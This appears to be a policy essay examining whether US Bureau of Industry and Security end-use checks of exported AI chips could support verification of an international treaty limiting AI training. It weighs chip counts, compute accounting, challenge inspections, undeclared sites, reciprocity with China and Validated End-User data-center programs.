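Scher and Thiergart describe inspections meant mainly to make sure that declared chips stay in place, with cameras left behind to watch them after the count. BIS has no general right to install a camera in a foreign data center, though it could ask for one as a condition of a license. Without a camera, a seal or a location signal from the chips, the count from an end-use check starts to go out of date as soon as the visit ends.

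The draft also requires that inspectors be able to get to the chips. For example, it suggests that a team should be able to reach any declared site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. A government could comply with every request for an end-use check and still make the visits very slow by letting companies scatter their chips across remote towns.

### How many chips exist

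BIS has good information about some chips and none about others. Exporters' filings and license applications give it a rough total of the chips sent to a country. Officers can then visit the buyers to find out how many are missing.

Suppose 50,000 AI chips have gone to one country and officers account for 46,000. How much the other 4,000 matter depends on the agreement. If they were H100s working together, they would need about three days to complete a training run that the draft treaty forbids. Under the milder design, 4,000 missing chips would be worrying, but 200 probably would not. An export agency can tolerate a small error in its count, but the draft treaty's threshold is so low that three missing servers with eight H100s each would be enough for an illegal cluster.

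Export records also leave out any chip that never crossed a border. An American company that buys chips in the United States and installs them there has no export to declare. China's emerging chip industry makes AI chips that may fall outside US jurisdiction, and BIS can't check those.

The draft avoids the problem by starting at the factory. Monitors would follow each chip from fabrication through packaging and sale to installation at a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and only two or three companies dominate the memory that AI chips need. Monitoring would cover only new chips, so governments would still have to find the millions that people already own. End-use checks could help find those outside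 the United States.

### What the chips compute

An officer who asks for contracts, bills and job logs can learn who the customers are and roughly how much capacity each one rents. It is much harder to prove that none of them is training a forbidden model.

Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the operator records what every chip did and inspectors verify the record, then work out whether enough chip time remains unexplained for a violation. A site with 10,000 H100s has 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. A run of 10^24 operations takes about 11,600 chip-days, or just under 4 percent of that. To rule out such a run, inspectors would need a reliable explanation for more than 96 percent of the site's computing every month. If a rule applied only above 10^26 operations, the site could not break the limit in a month even if none of its computing were explained,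 because its maximum is about 2.6 × 10^25.

To verify the record, inspectors would rerun part of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust not to leak secrets. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". It would be even harder for the BIS officer, because a Chinese operator would be handing its code to the government that restricts its access to chips.

Another approach is to make training physically difficult. Chips have to exchange far more data with each other when they train a model together than when they answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with links between groups too slow for training. An officer could check the cabling during an ordinary visit without seeing anyone's code, but someone would need to make sure nobody changed the cables afterwards.

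A single visit could not verify continued compliance with even the draft's simplest rule. An officer could easily confirm that an owner had obeyed an order to power down, since it is easy to see whether a server is on. But after the officer left, the owner of 10,000 chips could turn them back on for 28 hours.

Scher and colleagues think it is easier to detect the training of a new model than to show that an existing one is not being used for dangerous work, such as research toward superintelligence. At the time, they thought models did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much. They warned that monitoring would become harder as models improved, and models have improved a good deal since. BIS would learn very little about this kind of use from the customer list and chip count it can get from a data center.

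### Whether secret sites exist

BIS can follow a shipping record to an undeclared address, which helps against a smuggler whose own government will cooperate but much less when the government itself is hiding the site.

The draft treaty allows challenge inspections of suspected sites. The state must grant access within 24 hours, and until it does, officials from another party may search people and vehicles leaving the site. The treaty allows at most 20 such inspections a year on any one party's territory. BIS has made many more visits than that to China in a good year, but MOFCOM could refuse any of them.

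As written, the draft treaty would also let China refuse an inspection. A challenge inspection needs consensus in the Executive Council, whose first two members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. This is a serious weakness in a treaty meant mainly to reassure those two countries about each other. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused state has no vote. The other side would at least learn from a veto that something might be wrong, and the draft would let it respond with measures up to military strikes as a last resort, but a strike based on a refusal would be dangerous.

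The draft also relies on other ways to find secret sites, including satellites, spies and whistleblowers, whom the parties would offer asylum. Baker and colleagues put more weight on whistleblowers and interviews than on chance discoveries by inspectors. They caution that whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, so a small, carefully chosen team could keep a violation secret.

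Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of searching for data centers. They argue that secret data centers may be hard to detect, and that a developer could train one model across several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. The chip supply chain is narrow, so it is easier to monitor. End-use checks suit this strategy reasonably well, since an officer who finds 5,000 chips missing from their registered address has evidence of an unregistered site. BIS then has to find out where the chips went, perhaps by questioning the freight forwarder, and may be unable to trace them into a country that won't help.

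### Whether every party complies

Suppose the United States and China have both accepted a limit on AI training. BIS officers visit data centers in Johor, Singapore and, with MOFCOM's permission, Shenzhen, and find nothing wrong. Washington is now somewhat more confident about those three sites, but Beijing has learned nothing about a data center in Texas, where it would expect an American company to break the rules.

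Even with more officers, BIS could not use end-use checks to verify US compliance with an AI agreement. The checks cover what foreign companies do with American goods, and their purpose is to enforce American law. An American company that trains a model in Texas on chips it bought at home has not exported anything, so BIS has nothing to check, and the EAR set no limit on how much training the company may do there. BIS does not inspect US data centers on behalf of other states. China can't choose which sites BIS visits, send an observer or read the file afterwards.

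Sharing the end-use check files would help only a little, because they concern sites outside the United States that BIS selected and contain evidence that BIS collected. If Beijing suspected the United States of cheating, it would have no reason to believe American reports that everyone else was complying. The files might also reveal which companies BIS was investigating and how it had found them, so BIS would have good reason to withhold some of them.

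China can learn some things about US data centers without BIS. It has its own intelligence agencies, the largest data centers are hard to hide, and companies publicly announce many of them. But if Beijing knew only that a building in Texas held 100,000 chips, it couldn't tell whether they were serving customers or training a model above the limit.

Beijing's uncertainty would be a problem for Washington too. Baker and colleagues note that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they can't trust others to do the same, since one-sided restraint could leave them at a disadvantage. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A Chinese government that couldn't see into American data centers would have the same fear of losing ground, and could reasonably refuse to sign, or sign and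 cheat. The agreement would then fail even though end-use checks gave Washington information about China.

The draft treaty deals with this by giving the two countries matching access. Any approved training run above 10^22 operations needs permission from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, wherever it takes place. The technical body must pass everything it receives to both governments unfiltered. Each government also gathers its own intelligence, so neither has to trust the technical body completely.

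Other countries get less information than the United States and China, because the rule on unfiltered information names only those two, and they run the council until they agree to add another country. Brazil or France would have to rely on the technical body and assume that the two rivals would not secretly agree to overlook each other's violations. Even so, a third country would learn more than it does from end-use checks, which bring American officers onto its territory but don't let it see American sites.

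BIS already helps American sites prepare for IAEA inspectors, and it could do the same for AI inspectors at the data center in Texas. This would use some of the bureau's knowledge of chips and companies, but it would be very different from an end-use check because BIS would be giving someone else's inspectors access.

### What the checks could do before a treaty

Treaties take years to negotiate, and companies will keep buying chips in the meantime. Scher and colleagues warn that the more hardware spreads, the harder it will be to track. They want governments to start now by locating AI chips, studying smuggling routes and paying for trial verification projects. BIS already does some of this without a new treaty.

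Export controls can also simplify a later agreement. Scher and Thiergart note that if controls keep AI chips concentrated in a few countries, a verification system needs the cooperation of fewer governments. This benefit depends on the chips staying where BIS allows them to go, so end-use checks have a purpose beyond each sale.

Avellar and Grunewald make the best case for the checks as preparation for a broader AI agreement. They argue that export controls are a narrow setting in which to test methods that such an agreement may need, and that this work would immediately improve enforcement. They would use location signals from chips as a routine first check and save visits for high-risk exports or suspicious results. Smugglers could evade any single method, but each one makes smuggling harder, and using several makes it harder still.

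BIS could use such a trial to find out how often serial numbers fail to match for innocent reasons, how long it takes to test a random sample of servers, and whether data centers can keep usable logs of what their customers do. It could also plant fake servers or false records in a cooperating data center to measure how often its inspectors miss them. Baker and colleagues list pilot programs and "red teaming", in which friendly attackers try to defeat a system, among the things verification most needs.

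A method that catches smugglers might not catch a government. In Malaysia or Singapore, the buyers and brokers considered by Avellar and Grunewald have to hide from the local police as well as from BIS. Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheater is a well-resourced state that controls the site, the guards and the power supply, and can take chips apart in its own laboratories. Even if a camera worked perfectly for five years in Johor, it would not have been tested against such a state. The trial results would be most convincing on routine matters such as counting and record-keeping, and least convincing on tampering.

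Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet any device that intercepts data between chips. If BIS developed one alone, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect it was also an American listening device. BIS would do better to publish its designs early and let other governments examine them, although this would also let smugglers look for flaws.

Verifying how chips are used could also give China something in return. The United States restricts the sale of high-end chips to whole countries partly because it can't be sure how buyers will use them. Baker and colleagues suggest that, with reliable verification, American companies could sell more chips while the government still blocked military uses. China admitted officers in 2004 when more visits promised easier access to technology, and a similar offer might interest it again. The offer would have to outweigh the embarrassment of letting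 foreigners monitor Chinese data centers.

End-use checks would still be needed after a treaty came into force. The draft treaty lets the parties trade AI chips with each other under supervision, but it presumes that they will refuse sales to countries outside the agreement. Officers would have to watch for chips reaching those countries, much as they do now.

### Access by agreement

Some arrangements fall between an ordinary end-use check and a treaty inspection. The best documented is the 2024 Data Center Validated End-User program, which extended BIS's scheme for trusted buyers to data centers. As in the program BIS began in China in 2007, an approved site needs no separate license for each shipment, but its owner accepts extra conditions.

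The owner has to sign a statement agreeing "to allow on-site reviews by U.S. Government officials", according to the regulation as CustomsMobile reproduced it in June 2026. The reviews are to verify that the company is keeping to the conditions of its approval. When deciding whether to approve a company, officials also consider whether they need to visit first and whether it can prevent "misuse and diversion of computing resources", in the rule's words. "Misuse" covers more than the location of the chips. If BIS wrote a limit on training into the conditions, its officers could ask to see evidence that the data center was obeying it.

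The host government is involved from the start. Nixon Peabody's *New data center validated end user authorization* (2024) lists the host country's assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology among the factors that officials weigh. Export Compliance Daily (2024) quoted BIS as saying that a company's national government "will need to engage the Commerce and State Departments" to give these assurances. In its own announcement of the program, BIS wrote only that the requirements "may include" government assurances.

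Government assurances about safe use are an improvement on the 2007 program in China, where companies agreed to visits and MOFCOM then objected that it had not been asked. A government that has already vouched for a data center would find it awkward to turn away officers who came to check it. But an assurance about safe use is vaguer than a promise to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and a government could keep its assurance while still delaying inspectors.

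The access also lasts only as long as the deal does. A data center that no longer wants American chips can give up its Validated End-User status, and Washington can end the arrangement at any time. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revoked Validated End-User authorizations in China, according to its report to Congress for that year, so that Korean- and Taiwanese-owned chip factories there would need licenses for American equipment. BIS can put conditions on those licenses, but factories that relied on their trusted status will have seen how easily the United States can withdraw it.

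BIS also reported technology partnership agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. It said the agreements let the two countries invest in advanced American chips "under strong security conditions" and include commitments to keep chip exports consistent with US national security. The report doesn't specify whether American officials may enter the data centers, how much notice they must give or what happens if someone refuses. The conditions may well include visits, since the United States had a lot of leverage over two governments that badly wanted its chips, but outsiders can't assume so when nobody has described the inspection terms.

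G42, an Emirati AI company, is developing a framework meant to show how customers use its computing power. Avellar and Grunewald think their methods could support the framework. A company's account of its own customers would give BIS a useful starting point, but BIS would still need some way to test that account.

The trade agreements are broader. BIS and the US Trade Representative secured export-control clauses in Agreements on Reciprocal Trade with several countries. According to BIS, the clauses require the partners to align with American controls and coordinate on export enforcement. A partner that took this seriously might arrange end-use checks quickly, share customs records or send its own police to a suspicious warehouse. BIS does not mention any duty to admit its officers. The word "reciprocal" is also misleading here, since the partner aligns with American rules and BIS describes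 no right for the partner to inspect a data center in the United States.

BIS could also make regular visits, inventory logs or cameras a condition of the licenses it has required since November 2026 for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. But Morrison Foerster describes an exception for American-owned buyers, so these conditions would miss many data centers that American cloud companies run there. The exception may be sensible if the aim is to keep chips away from China, but an AI agreement would have to cover American companies too.

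Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would use the same leverage to bring countries into an international system. It would start by giving each advanced chip a unique identity and registering its owner, then add random audits. Inspectors would report to an international agency with many members, so a host government might find them easier to accept than BIS officers.

Access to chips is a strong incentive to accept inspections for a country like Malaysia, which wants data centers and has to import the hardware. It would be a much weaker incentive for the United States to admit foreign inspectors, because American companies design most of the chips and Washington already decides who may buy them. It also gives China less reason to join an agreement as Chinese companies get better at making their own chips.
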